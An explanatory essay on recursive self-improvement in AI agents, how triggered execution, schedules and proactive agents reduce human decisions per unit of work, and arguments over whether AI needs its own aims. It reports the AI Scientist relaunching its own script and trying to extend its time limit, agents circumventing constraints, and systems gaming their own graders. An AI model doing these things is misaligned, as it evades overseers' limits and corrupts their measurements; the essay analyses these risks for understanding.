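# Can current AI systems improve themselves, and does it matter that they run only when triggered?

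## How AI models run, and what recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could make a better AI system, which could then make a better one still, and so on. Some people expect this loop to carry machines far past human ability. Today's chatbots compute a reply when someone sends them a message, then do nothing until the next message arrives. People often doubt that a system that runs this way could improve itself without limit.

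The doubt that current AI systems can improve themselves combines two facts. A model runs only when something calls it, and nothing inside it changes while it works. Both are true of a model on its own, but they describe the software that companies now build around models much less accurately. A good deal of the research on self-improvement is about that software.

### Training, use and the agent loop

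A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude or ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for computing with them. Training sets the weights. The developer's computers feed the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Later stages of training reward good answers, or code that passes its tests.

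The developer then stops training and releases the model. To produce a reply, a computer runs the incoming text through the weights to get a fragment of a word, adds the fragment to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. None of these steps changes the weights, however many questions the model answers. The model also retains nothing between messages in a conversation, so the software supplies the earlier messages again with each new one.

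Developers keep the weights fixed for practical reasons. Updating them takes more computation than generating a reply. One set of weights serves many customers, who would not want each other's conversations to alter it. Developers also want people to use the version they have tested for safety. Researchers do make exceptions, as in test-time training, where a program updates the weights during use in response to the current question or session. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts this as a separate method.

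A model on its own is therefore a reactive system: text goes in, text comes out, and the run ends. To get an agent, a programmer puts the model inside a loop. The code around the model is the harness. It holds the standing instructions, the tools the model may use, any stored notes, and the rule for when to stop. Stripped down, it looks like this:

```
history = [goal]
while not finished(history) and budget_left():
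    action = model(history)        # one call; the weights stay as they are
    result = run(action)           # edit a file, run a test, search the web
    history = history + [action, result]
```

When a person asks for a bug fix, the request sets the goal and starts the `while` loop. If the job takes two hundred model calls, the loop makes all of them. The model still only reacts to the text it receives in each call, but the system can pursue the goal over an afternoon because the loop feeds each result back in as the next input.

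The harness considerably affects how capable the system is. Philipp Schmid reports in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that the makers of the coding agent Cline raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, from 47% to 57% by tuning the harness by hand, without changing the weights. The harness is text and code on a disk, which is what coding agents are built to edit. Chen, Wang and Qu call an agent editing its own harness the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

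A model with frozen weights that runs only when called can still change a file, and the next call can start from the changed file even if nothing happens in between. This answers the simplest form of the doubt that such a model could improve itself.

### Good's argument and the seed AI

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the idea of machines that improve machines in 1965, long before language models. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", after which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, opens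 its history with this passage.

A machine that designs better than people do will presumably produce a better machine, but the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't establish how much better it will be, or how much harder the next improvement will be. An explosion requires the gains from each step to outpace the increase in difficulty.

Good's machine builds another machine rather than altering itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, later coined the term "seed AI" for a system that people make just capable enough to improve its own intelligence, including its architecture, and to continue from there. For software, the difference between building a successor and editing itself is smaller than it seems, because an edited copy with a new version number fits either description. In both accounts, the improvement comes from the machine's skill at design, and neither account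 depends on what starts the machine running.

For decades nobody could build anything of the kind. Now parts of the loop are routine engineering, as Chen, Wang and Qu describe. Models revise their drafts, train on data they generated, and rewrite their harnesses. Observers disagree about what this amounts to, though much of the disagreement is about terminology. CSET reports that some see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see only people using better tools.

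### Retrying, improving and recursion

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how a company's software reads dates. The agent's first edit fails a test, so it processes the error message and edits the code again, and the test passes. This improves the date code but doesn't change the agent, which will start its next job with the same abilities.

On Tuesday, during another repair, the agent writes a small script that finds which recent change caused a test to fail. It saves the script in the folder from which the harness loads tools, so every later job can use it. This improves the system without changing the model's weights.

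On Thursday someone asks the agent to make its own harness more reliable. The agent runs Tuesday's script, finds that the harness cuts off long error messages, and fixes the fault. This is recursive because an earlier improvement has helped produce a later one, and complete error messages should make the next fault even easier to find. If Tuesday's script had filled in invoices instead, the agent would have become more useful but no better at improving itself.

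The example is a coding agent because an agent's harness is code, so skill at coding is also skill at changing agents. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) gives this as the motive for building such a system, because gains in coding ability may help with the next round of edits and, the authors hope, compound.

"Retrying a failed task is easy to mistake for learning," as Schmid puts it. *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (2026) illustrates the difference with an agent that writes proofs for a computer to check. Suppose the checker rejects a proof because it contains an unknown name, but the model did define that name and a fault in the harness deleted the definition before the checker ran. Adding the definition again and retrying can fail indefinitely, while one repair to the harness helps every later proof that would have hit the same fault.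 The paper therefore uses an inner loop, which repairs a single proof while the procedure stays fixed, and an outer loop, which edits the procedure. Neither loop changes the model's weights.

Not everyone distinguishes between the terms. *AREX* (2026), which presents an agent for research questions, uses "recursive self-improvement" for a process in which the agent drafts an answer, scores its confidence in it, and then accepts the draft, refines it or starts over. Only the answer to that one question improves, so this process corresponds to Monday's work in the coding example.

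A higher score doesn't show whether an AI system has become better at making improvements, because an improver that never gets better can still produce a better system round after round. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate claims about the final system from claims about the process that improved it. They propose a swap test to show whether the improver itself has gained. The earlier and later improvers each produce a successor from the same starting system with the same budget, and the successors are compared on tasks not used in development. Of the 26 studies in their sample that claimed a better improver, only 4 compared an earlier and a later one from identical starting points at a matched budget, so most of these claims lack the experiment that would isolate the improver's gains.

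### What can change

An AI system can improve several things, and they differ mainly in how long the change lasts.

- **Outputs.** The agent revises an answer, a proof or a piece of code. The gain ends with the task, as far as the agent is concerned.
- **Memory.** The agent saves notes on what worked, and the harness puts them into later calls. The change lasts as long as the notes do, though bad notes last just as long as good ones.
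- **The harness.** The agent edits its tools, instructions, search strategy or stopping rule. These edits can pile up indefinitely.
- **Weights.** The system generates training data or scores answers, and a training run changes the model itself. Test-time training does this for a session. An ordinary training run makes the change permanent for that version.
- **A successor.** The system helps to design and train a new model, which may share none of its weights.

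A model can make the first three kinds of changes while its weights stay frozen. Changing the weights or creating a new model requires a training run, which needs computing hardware, data, and a program to start it, not just write access to a folder.

The grader is the test or judge that decides whether a change counts as an improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu base their main distinction on it. In what they call bounded self-refinement, the system improves against a fixed grader outside its control. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement, and no fixed outside standard remains. This is risky because a system that can change its own grader can raise its score without getting better at the task.

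The survey sorts its papers by what improves and by how much people are still involved. It counts 393 papers on behaviour during use (which covers answers, harnesses and test-time training), 340 on training on self-generated data or rewards, 318 on the grader, and 139 on AI research itself. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety. Human involvement is highest when a person reviews every change, as when a programmer reads an agent's edits before accepting them. At the middle level, an automatic test picks the changes, and people audit the outcome and decide what to release. At the lowest level, the system proposes, checks and applies its own changes with no human review.

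Nearly all the papers study bounded self-refinement, and most sit in the middle of that second axis. Work with no human review is rare in every category. The counts are rough because a single annotator sorted the papers, largely by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts. The survey also covers only published work, and the companies with the strongest systems publish selectively. Still, the published literature is overwhelmingly about systems that improve against a standard somebody else set, and only a large number of sorting errors would change that finding.

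### The definitions now in use

Everyone who uses the term "recursive self-improvement" seriously has some kind of loop in mind, but they disagree about what must be fed back through it and whether people may take part.

Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, uses one of the more permissive definitions. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define the term as a loop that revises an AI research agent's code, with each accepted rewrite becoming the agent that the next round edits. Their experiment, designed to fit this definition, ran for eight days without human intervention and produced seven accepted rewrites. However, a separate agent, developed by Weco's staff, wrote the edits, and it stayed the same throughout.

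*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* does not call an earlier system self-improving, because one agent did the tasks and another made the improvements. The difference is easiest to see in code.

```
separate editor:    next_agent = editor(agent)
self-editing:       next_agent = agent(agent)
```

In the first line of work, the same editor rewrites an agent that gets better each round. In the second, an agent rewrites its own code, so it can use its gains from one round in the next. Only the second has the structure of Good's argument. Srikanth and colleagues also tried using one of the improved agents as the editor. It continued to produce accepted rewrites, but they could not establish that it edited better than the original editor.

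The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a policy project, defines recursive self-improvement as a system improving its own architecture, training process or code, then using the improved version to make further improvements. This definition does not exclude human help. Schmid's essay sets stricter requirements. A change must last, improve future performance, and improve the system's ability to find further improvements. The system must also strengthen its own grader without learning to cheat it. Schmid knows of no public system that does this, and so concludes that present systems show self-improvement without recursion. These requirements seem too strict for a general definition. An agent that kept getting better at rewriting itself against a fixed and difficult test would be recursive in any ordinary sense of the word, even if the test eventually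 became too easy to guide it.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the UK government's AI Security Institute both reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI development that needs no human involvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, applies the term to the full automation of AI research and development, without the need for human intervention, and calls the growing share of the work that people hand over to AI "AI R&D automation". News coverage tends to follow the same usage. In Axios, Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) defines the term as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance".

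Weco's eight-day run counts as recursive self-improvement under Weco's own definition and under none of the others, though the reasons differ.

| Definition | What the loop must contain | Weco's run |
|---|---|---|
| Srikanth and colleagues | Each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits | Yes |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The improved version makes the next improvement | Not in the main run, where the editor stayed the same |
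| Schmid | The system also gets better at improving itself, and strengthens its own grader | No; the grader stayed fixed |
| AI Security Institute | AI carries out all of AI research and development, with no need for people | No; people chose the tasks, the models and the grader |
| Anthropic | An AI system designs and develops its successor with full autonomy | No; the run rewrote a harness and trained no successor to the model |

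Whether the work inside the large AI companies counts as recursive self-improvement also depends on the definition. In May, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) suggested that it "may already be underway", because people had long used AI in designing AI and new coding models could debug themselves, though it noted that humans were still in the loop. A month later Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, but said of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." The two accounts are factually consistent. AI systems were doing much of the work of building AI systems, while people chose the problems and judged the results. That counts as recursive self-improvement if the term means a feedback loop, but not yet if the loop has to run without people. At the end of November the AI Security Institute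 still described people as setting research priorities and deciding which ideas and results to pursue.

The middle definition, which requires the improved system to carry out the next improvement, is probably the most useful minimum. It excludes retrying, which the loosest definition allows, and leaves the degree of human involvement as a separate question. A loop in which a person approves each round is still a loop, though it is slower and the person can stop it.

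None of these definitions mentions a system that runs all the time or starts itself. The definitions from Anthropic and the AI Security Institute come closest, because a loop is not fully automatic if a person has to start every round. But a scheduled job can start each round instead, or the program that runs one round can start the next as its last step.

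## What "execute only when triggered" can mean

Someone who says that AI systems execute only when triggered could mean any of five things:

1. No computation happens without a call.
2. A person makes each call.
3. Each call ends after a bounded task.
4. Nothing carries over from one call to the next.
5. The system does only what the request specified.

All five roughly describe an early chatbot, which is probably why people treat them as the same thing. AI systems still do no computation without a call, because no software does. The other four are design choices, and by late 2026 many products have dropped them.

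The word "call" adds to the confusion because it can mean a single use of the model or a whole run. A run starts with a trigger and may contain hundreds of uses of the model.

### Every program needs a call

A program runs because something started it, such as a person clicking an icon, the operating system reaching a scheduled time, a message arriving over the network, or another program calling it. This is true of a spreadsheet, the software in a thermostat, and a computer worm, which is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. Somebody launches the worm once, and after that each copy starts the next, so the worm can keep spreading and doing harm even though every copy runs only when triggered.

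The call doesn't have to be recent, either. A web server starts when its machine boots and may then loop for months, handling requests as they come in. A program can also seem to run all the time when a clock is starting it every minute to check for work. Most users will never notice that it was off in between. Some AI products sold as "always on" seem to work partly like this. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, review the user's connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations.

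The statement that no computation happens without a call rules out only a model that starts computing without a trigger. Good's argument does not depend on such a model.

### From a chat reply to a program that sets its own alarm

When a person sends a chatbot a question, the message is the trigger. The person decides what to ask and whether to ask anything more. The model produces a reply and the run ends. Each new message comes with the earlier ones, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list memory among the things each account keeps, so it is only narrowly true that nothing carries over between runs.

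A person can also trigger every run without deciding much. In October 2026 OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its coding agent, that drafts the user's next message. The user presses Tab to accept the draft and then sends it. Someone who accepts one draft after another still triggers every run, but the software writes the instructions.

A person starts a coding agent's run by asking for a new feature or a bug fix. The agent loop then keeps calling the model, sometimes for hours. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI released in July, can work on a project for hours, dividing it into smaller steps and completing them independently, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Coding tasks that run on OpenAI's computers continue while the user's computer is asleep. The person chooses the goal, the files and tools the agent may use, and perhaps which actions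 need approval, but doesn't choose each step, such as running the tests a fourth time or rewriting a function instead of patching it. The task has a defined end, but nobody knows at the start how many calls it will take to get there.

A run can also start on a schedule. OpenAI's guide *Automations* (April 2026) describes Codex returning at a set time to do a job without waiting for a request. Some of these automations continue an earlier conversation, so the new run starts with the results of the old one. OpenAI also offers a ready-made agent that pulls data every Friday, draws the charts, writes a summary and sends the team a report. A person chooses the job and the day only once, so a run in November can still depend on a decision made in July.

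Events work in much the same way. The user describes what to watch for and what to do about it, a connected app sends a notice when something changes, and the notice starts the run. One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that updates a presentation whenever new feedback arrives by email. Here the person who starts the run isn't the one who decided on it. A customer who writes in to complain starts an agent on somebody else's account, probably without knowing the agent exists. The complaint becomes part of the model's input, so the customer also has some influence over what the run does.

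An agent can also trigger other agents. Since October, the most powerful model setting in ChatGPT has been able to put several agents to work in parallel on different parts of one task. In the usual design for such systems, a person writes the first request, and a lead agent then divides up the task and writes the instructions for the other agents.

A program that schedules its own next run goes a step further. The change from an ordinary scheduled job is small:

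```
a person sets the schedule:
    schedule(agent, task, "every Friday at 9:00")

the agent sets the schedule:
    next_task, next_time = agent(task)
    schedule(agent, next_task, next_time)
```

In the first version, a person picks the task and the time. In the second, each run outputs the next task and the time to start it, and the clock triggers the program again at that time. A person started the first run but may never start another. A log of what triggered each run would look much the same in both versions, because every entry would list the clock.

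Codex, a product people already use, can schedule tasks for itself and wake up to continue a long project, "potentially across days or weeks", according to OpenAI as quoted by The Decoder. In August 2026 Gizmodo reported on code for a mode OpenAI had not yet announced, in which Codex would keep working until the user put it to sleep. Another setting in the code, "Proactivity", appeared to let the agent create follow-up tasks unprompted and keep working after finishing the original request.

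The table shows how the four claims apply to each case. The claim that no computation happens without a call is true in all of them.

| Case | A person makes each call | Each call ends after a bounded task | Nothing carries over | Only what the request specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | Yes | Yes | Only if memory is off and the conversation is new | Yes, though the wording is left to the model |
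| Coding agent working for hours | Only the first | Usually, but the amount of work is open | No; edited files and notes remain | Usually, though the agent picks the steps |
| Agent woken by a clock or an email | No | Each run does, but the runs keep coming | Often not | Yes, under a standing instruction |
| Agent that starts other agents | Only the first | Usually | No; agents pass on their results | Agents write most of the requests |
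| Program that schedules its next run | Only the first | Not necessarily | No | Not if it also picks the next task |

### Dots and Muse

In most of these cases, a person at least named the task. Over the past year or so, companies have been selling products that find their own tasks. An early one was OpenAI's Pulse, a feature that did research overnight or between chats and then presented the results. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced it with the words "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation". OpenAI reasoned that a chatbot is limited by what people know to ask for and leaves the next step to them.

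Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both released in September 2026, take this much further. Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's data centres, with a browser and access to the user's connected accounts. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says it keeps working after people close the app and returns when something changes or it needs approval. It also remembers details a person mentioned once and uses them to make suggestions nobody asked for. Each OpenAI agent, called a dot, also has its own cloud computer. When its user isn't working with it, it reads through their connected apps to look for ways to help.

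*Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats two examples from OpenAI's launch. Inside the company, dots (the agents) start investigating when a bug report appears in Slack, a workplace chat program. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. The bug report is an ordinary event trigger. The invoice is more interesting because the tester hadn't asked for one or told the agent to look for missing ones. He had connected his accounts and given the agent a general brief to be useful.

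*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's December announcement extending the product to cheaper subscriptions, gives more examples of this kind. A dot might find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-matching policy, and start a refund request after the user agrees. It might also watch for flats that fit a budget. OpenAI calls these "ongoing responsibilities", which, unlike tasks, have no natural end.

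These are the companies' own descriptions, and the examples are presumably among the best they had, so they are poor evidence of how often the agents do something useful. They are still good evidence of how the companies designed the products, which is what matters here. Dots and Muse do not wait for a person to trigger each call. They take on work with no fixed end, carry memory forward, and do things that no request specified.

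These agents are limited by the permissions they have. Dots use read-only tools for their unprompted research, so a dot can look through a calendar at that stage but can't change it. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and shows the user a record of what it has done and plans to do. Users can also adjust how proactive it is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. A chatbot's actions were largely determined by the user's request, whereas these agents choose what to do within limits the user sets. That leaves open whether such a system has aims of its own.

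Some checks happen without a person. A second agent, which Meta calls the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the user only when needed. ChatGPT Work also uses models to review important actions in connected apps before they happen.

Cost also limits how much these agents run. Every background check uses computing time, which the company pays for whether or not the check finds anything. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes Dots as compute-heavy, and OpenAI cited improved efficiency when it opened them to a cheaper tier. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase* (The Decoder) reports that Altman expects the phase after chatbots and agents to be proactive AI that runs constantly in the background, and notes that many companies already face spiralling costs. If running a model becomes much cheaper, there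 will be less reason to leave it idle between requests.

### The AI Scientist that relaunched itself

Codex can schedule its own work because OpenAI built it to. In 2024 a research system called The AI Scientist restarted itself, which no one had planned. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had developed it with academic partners to carry out machine-learning research from start to finish. The developers supplied starter code on a topic. The system then proposed ideas, edited the code to test them, ran the experiments, wrote a paper on the results and passed it to an automated reviewer, for about $15 per paper.

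In one run, the system edited the code to include a system call, which is a request to the operating system, that started the script again. Each new copy did the same, so the script kept launching itself endlessly. In another run, the experiments hit a time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Sakana listed both incidents under "Bloopers" and recommended sandboxing, which means running a program in a closed environment with restricted access to everything else.

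Each of those launches had a trigger. People chose the topic, the starter code and the procedure, and they started the system. After the edit, the script kept launching itself, though nobody had decided that it should.

The relaunch didn't make the AI Scientist any better at research, either. The same script started over and over, which used up computing time. The coding agent that saved a useful debugging script on Tuesday did improve, even though a person started each of its jobs. Whether a system can start itself is a separate question from whether it can improve itself, and the AI Scientist's relaunch is evidence only about the first.

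Sakana's explanation was that the system sometimes tries to increase its chance of success. That fits the time limit fairly well, but the relaunch looks at least as much like an ordinary programming mistake. A model told to get an experiment running may well write a line that runs it, even though the harness was about to do that anyway. Sakana's short account doesn't settle which explanation is right, so the incident is weak evidence that the system was trying to keep itself running. It is much better evidence that a program able to edit and execute code can create new triggers, including by accident.

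That version used models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4o. Sakana AI kept working on the system and published it in *Nature* in March 2026. When the company announced a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, it listed failures it had seen over two years, including agents that find shortcuts around their constraints. It called such failures the central engineering problem of the field.

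### Work per human decision

If almost anything can be a trigger, knowing that a system has one says little about how closely people control it. It is more useful to ask how much work the system does for each decision a person makes. In its simplest form:

```
work per decision = model calls / human decisions
```

Suppose a job needs 1,000 model calls of 20 seconds each. Ana does it through a chat window. She reads each result and types the next instruction, which takes her a minute each time. The model computes for about five and a half hours, and Ana spends nearly seventeen hours reading and typing. Ben gives the same job to an agent. He types one instruction, which takes a minute, and the agent makes all 1,000 calls that afternoon.

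Both systems execute only when triggered. Ana decided 1,000 times what should happen next and Ben decided once.

| Arrangement | Model calls | Human decisions | Calls per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana instructs every call | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Ben approves the work so far after every 50 calls | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Ben gives one instruction | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Ben schedules the job every night for a year | 365,000 | 1 | 365,000 |
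| The job schedules its own next run | No fixed number | 1 | No limit until something stops it |

The number of runs grows even faster if a run can start more than one other run. If each starts two, there will have been 2,047 runs in total after ten further generations. At 1,000 model calls per run, one instruction leads to about two million calls.

The ratio matters because each decision is a chance to notice that something has gone wrong. Suppose one call in 200, at random, takes the work in a direction the person would have rejected. Ana sees it before the next call. Ben's run will contain about five such calls, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1%. The first will typically come about 200 calls in, and hundreds of later calls may build on it before Ben looks at the result. Agents catch many of their own mistakes by running tests, which lowers the risk, but Ben might have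 objected to something the tests don't measure.

While Ben is watching the agent, it is reasonable to say that he keeps deciding to let it run, because he could stop it whenever he likes. This is much less reasonable if he has closed the app and gone to bed, and an agent that works overnight is useful because he can do that.

Counting calls is a crude measure. A spam filter may check a million messages after one person switches it on, but few people worry about that, because it does the same narrow task each time and can only change where a message goes. People also make some decisions more carefully than others. Ben could approve twenty batches of work without reading any of them. The ratio is most informative when the system has broad permissions and the results of one call shape the next.

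It also matters when an agent asks for approval. Dots and Muse ask before actions that would be hard to undo, such as making a purchase or emailing someone else. This is sensible for errands, since a bad draft does little harm if nobody sends it. It would work less well for an agent that edits its own harness, because the important step might be an edit to a few lines of a file that looks like hundreds of harmless edits and sends nothing to anyone.

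Suppose the 1,000 calls go into improving a coding agent, and each round of editing and testing takes 100 of them. Ben's single instruction then starts ten rounds. If every round produces a change that passes the tests, and each new version carries out the next round, versions that Ben has never examined do the last nine. Weco's eight-day run was similar, except that a separate editor made the changes. Ana could complete the same ten rounds by triggering every call herself, but it would take her more than two working days, and she would have 1,000 chances to stop.

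## Whether recursive self-improvement needs an agent with its own aims

When Ana improves a coding agent by triggering every call herself, a sceptic can say that the agent isn't improving itself at all. Ana wants a better agent, and the software does a small piece of work for her each time she presses a key. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Current AI systems run only when something triggers them.
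2. A system that runs only when triggered has no lasting aims.
3. Recursive self-improvement needs a system that lastingly aims at its own improvement.
4. Therefore current AI systems cannot carry out recursive self-improvement.

The opening premise is true of all software, so the argument depends on the two claims about aims. There is a reasonable case for both. Improving an AI system takes many rounds, and most attempts fail. Something has to keep pursuing the goal through the failures, abandon approaches that aren't working, and use earlier results to decide what to try next. A model that starts from nothing at every call can't do this, so it is done by people or by software they wrote for the job. On this view, the AI system is a tool in a human research programme, however much of the code it writes, and the programme ends when the people lose interest.

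Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, come close to arguing that recursive self-improvement needs a lasting aim. They give three reasons why today's AI cannot make itself smarter. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs. When models help to improve AI systems, by generating training data or writing harness code, they do so within a loop that people started. And the systems have no goals of their own, since even an agent's goal is kept outside the model and has to be put back in every cycle. Riemer and Peter don't say outright that a lasting aim is necessary, but it is hard to see why the point about goals would matter otherwise.

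Some sceptics raise objections that would apply even if AI models had their own aims. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and that the AI companies avoid the problem by assuming their models will work it out.

### Where an agent keeps its aim

Riemer and Peter are right about where the goal is stored. During one long run, the goal stays in the history that the harness passes to the model, and between runs it can be in a file.

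Suppose Ben saves a goal in a file, "Get the tests to finish in under a minute without removing any", and schedules an agent to run every night. On Monday the agent cuts the time from ten minutes to six and leaves a note that two of the tests fail when they run in parallel with the others. On Tuesday the model retains nothing from Monday, but the harness gives it the goal and the note. It runs those two tests separately and gets the time down to four minutes. After a month the same aim has guided thirty runs, though it is stored in Ben's file and not in the model's weights.

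The whole system pursues the goal, including the loop, the harness and the prompt. Riemer and Peter point out that nothing happens inside the model without these parts, but any goal-directed machine would stop if you removed the part that stores its goal. A thermostat with no temperature setting, for example, doesn't heat the house to any particular temperature. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler imagines a brilliant expert who can no longer form long-term memories, and notes that we would still call the expert intelligent. Drexler uses the case to separate competence from learning, but it also applies to aims, because the expert could carry on a project for years with a good notebook and a colleague who opens it at the right page each morning.

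So a system that runs only when triggered can have a lasting aim, but much of the sceptic's claim still holds. Ben wrote the goal. If he changes the file to ask for better documentation, Wednesday's run will most likely work on documentation and not try to return to the tests. A person who cared about the tests would object. The part of the claim that holds is that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or a harness tries to give them some, as one contributor says in the discussion of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares.

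*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) argues that AI systems lack a drive to survive by default because of how they are trained. Evolution selected whole animals for surviving and reproducing, so the drive to survive shapes everything they do. Training selects weights for doing well on tasks, and the usual procedure doesn't reward a particular system for continuing to exist. Drexler calls the result "responsive agency", meaning that the system applies its intelligence when it receives a prompt or a role. He also lists exceptions. Models learn from text written by people who do want to survive and gain power, and may imitate them. Reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for the results of its actions, can also produce goal-directed behaviour, and so can software built to maintain goals. These exceptions cover much of how AI companies now make agents, so the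 default may not tell us much about their future products.

In this argument, the sceptic conflates two kinds of aim. An assigned aim is a goal that somebody has stored where it will guide later runs. A system's own aim is one it would keep pursuing even if people stopped supplying it or tried to change it. Triggered systems can clearly have assigned aims, so if recursive self-improvement needs only an assigned aim, the argument fails at its second premise. The sceptic therefore has to show that recursive self-improvement needs an aim of the system's own.

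Recursive self-improvement doesn't depend on whether a computer can have its own aims. A procedure that tests each new version and keeps the better one will produce better versions whether or not anything in it wants them. Some would say that no computer can have aims. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow argues in *Computers Don't Want* (2025) that a computer only follows instructions, and that apparently goal-directed behaviour is a property of its training. Readers replied by asking what brains do that isn't computation.

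### Drexler's AI services

Much of Drexler's 2019 report argues that recursive improvement doesn't need an agent with its own aims. AI technology improves through research and development, which consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as devising training algorithms, building tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these jobs requires an all-round intelligence, and a different AI system could do each one. Drexler says such systems provide "services". A service takes a request, does a bounded task with limited resources, and returns the result. One of his examples is a translation program, which might contain more knowledge about the world than any person has and still only translate text.

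Improvement becomes recursive when AI services help build AI. Suppose a laboratory's code-writing service writes a routine that trains models faster. A training service uses the routine to produce a better code-writing model. A testing service confirms that the model is better, and the laboratory installs it as the new code-writing service. The next time someone requests a training routine, the new service writes an even faster one. Each service completed a bounded task on request, and none edited itself or aimed to become more capable, but the earlier improvement still helped produce the later one.

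Drexler thinks AI could fully automate AI research. The tasks in AI research are human tasks, so if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate those too. The evidence in 2019 was modest. Researchers had built programs that searched for better training algorithms and network designs, but people still defined the range of options to search. Drexler expected people to keep doing so for some time, with automation making each of their ideas quicker to test.

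The economist Robin Hanson had described something similar in 2008, in an essay reprinted in a collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky. In his account, ordinary companies use tools to improve other tools, and the chain of improvements can loop back to the tools it started with. No single tool in the loop has to be clever or have aims of its own.

According to Drexler, people can stay involved without slowing the loop much if they don't perform any of its steps themselves, since a person doing one step delays all the others. They can still set objectives, or watch for trouble and intervene when necessary, while the loop keeps running.

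In the report, Drexler also complained that people assumed an intelligence explosion would have to wait for agents capable of open-ended self-improvement. He wrote that this assumption had encouraged "skepticism and complacency", and his example of the complacency was a 2017 essay by the AI researcher François Chollet on why an intelligence explosion is impossible. Anyone who watches only for a machine that sets out to improve itself could miss a laboratory that uses separate tools to do the same work.

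The laboratory as a whole has an aim, even if no service does. Somebody decided that faster training was worth having, and the testing service applies that decision every time it accepts or rejects a model. But this doesn't help the sceptic, because the laboratory's aim was assigned, like the one Ben put in a file.

A more serious objection is that research may not divide so neatly. Someone has to notice that an odd result in the chip work explains a failure in training, and then change the plan for both. A service that coordinated the others over several months, keeping and revising the agenda, would look a lot like an agent. Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that combinations of well-behaved components could behave unexpectedly. These concessions weaken the report's case that services are a safe route to advanced AI. They weaken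 its account of recursive improvement less, because a coordinator with a stored agenda still needs no aim of its own.

The account doesn't show that improvement would be fast or continue for long. Drexler writes that progress per unit of human effort could rise "without obvious bound", which is weaker than saying there is no bound. No one had run such a loop from end to end. Weco's eight-day run is a small, partial example. It shows improvement without a self-directed agent, but not recursion, because the editor never improved.

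If even one mechanism for recursive self-improvement can work without an agent that has its own aims, then such an agent isn't necessary. It might still be better at improving itself. Whether it would start without being asked is a separate dispute. Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems would tend to want to improve themselves, while Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most would have good reasons not to.

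### Tools, oracles and genies

Drexler was joining an argument that had begun in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Singularity Institute was the organisation where Yudkowsky worked, and it expected advanced AI to take the form of an agent. Karnofsky thought it had neglected the alternative of "tool AI". Both kinds of system work out which action would best achieve some goal, given the available data. They differ in what they do next:

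```
tool:    show(best_action(goal, data))
agent:   run(best_action(goal, data))
```

Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it or not. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so they can build a system that only displays its conclusions. He thought this should be the default picture of how artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) would work.

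*Tools versus agents* illustrates the attraction of an AI that only displays its plans. A powerful AI asked to prevent human suffering might come up with one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases. If it only displays them, a person can reject the first.

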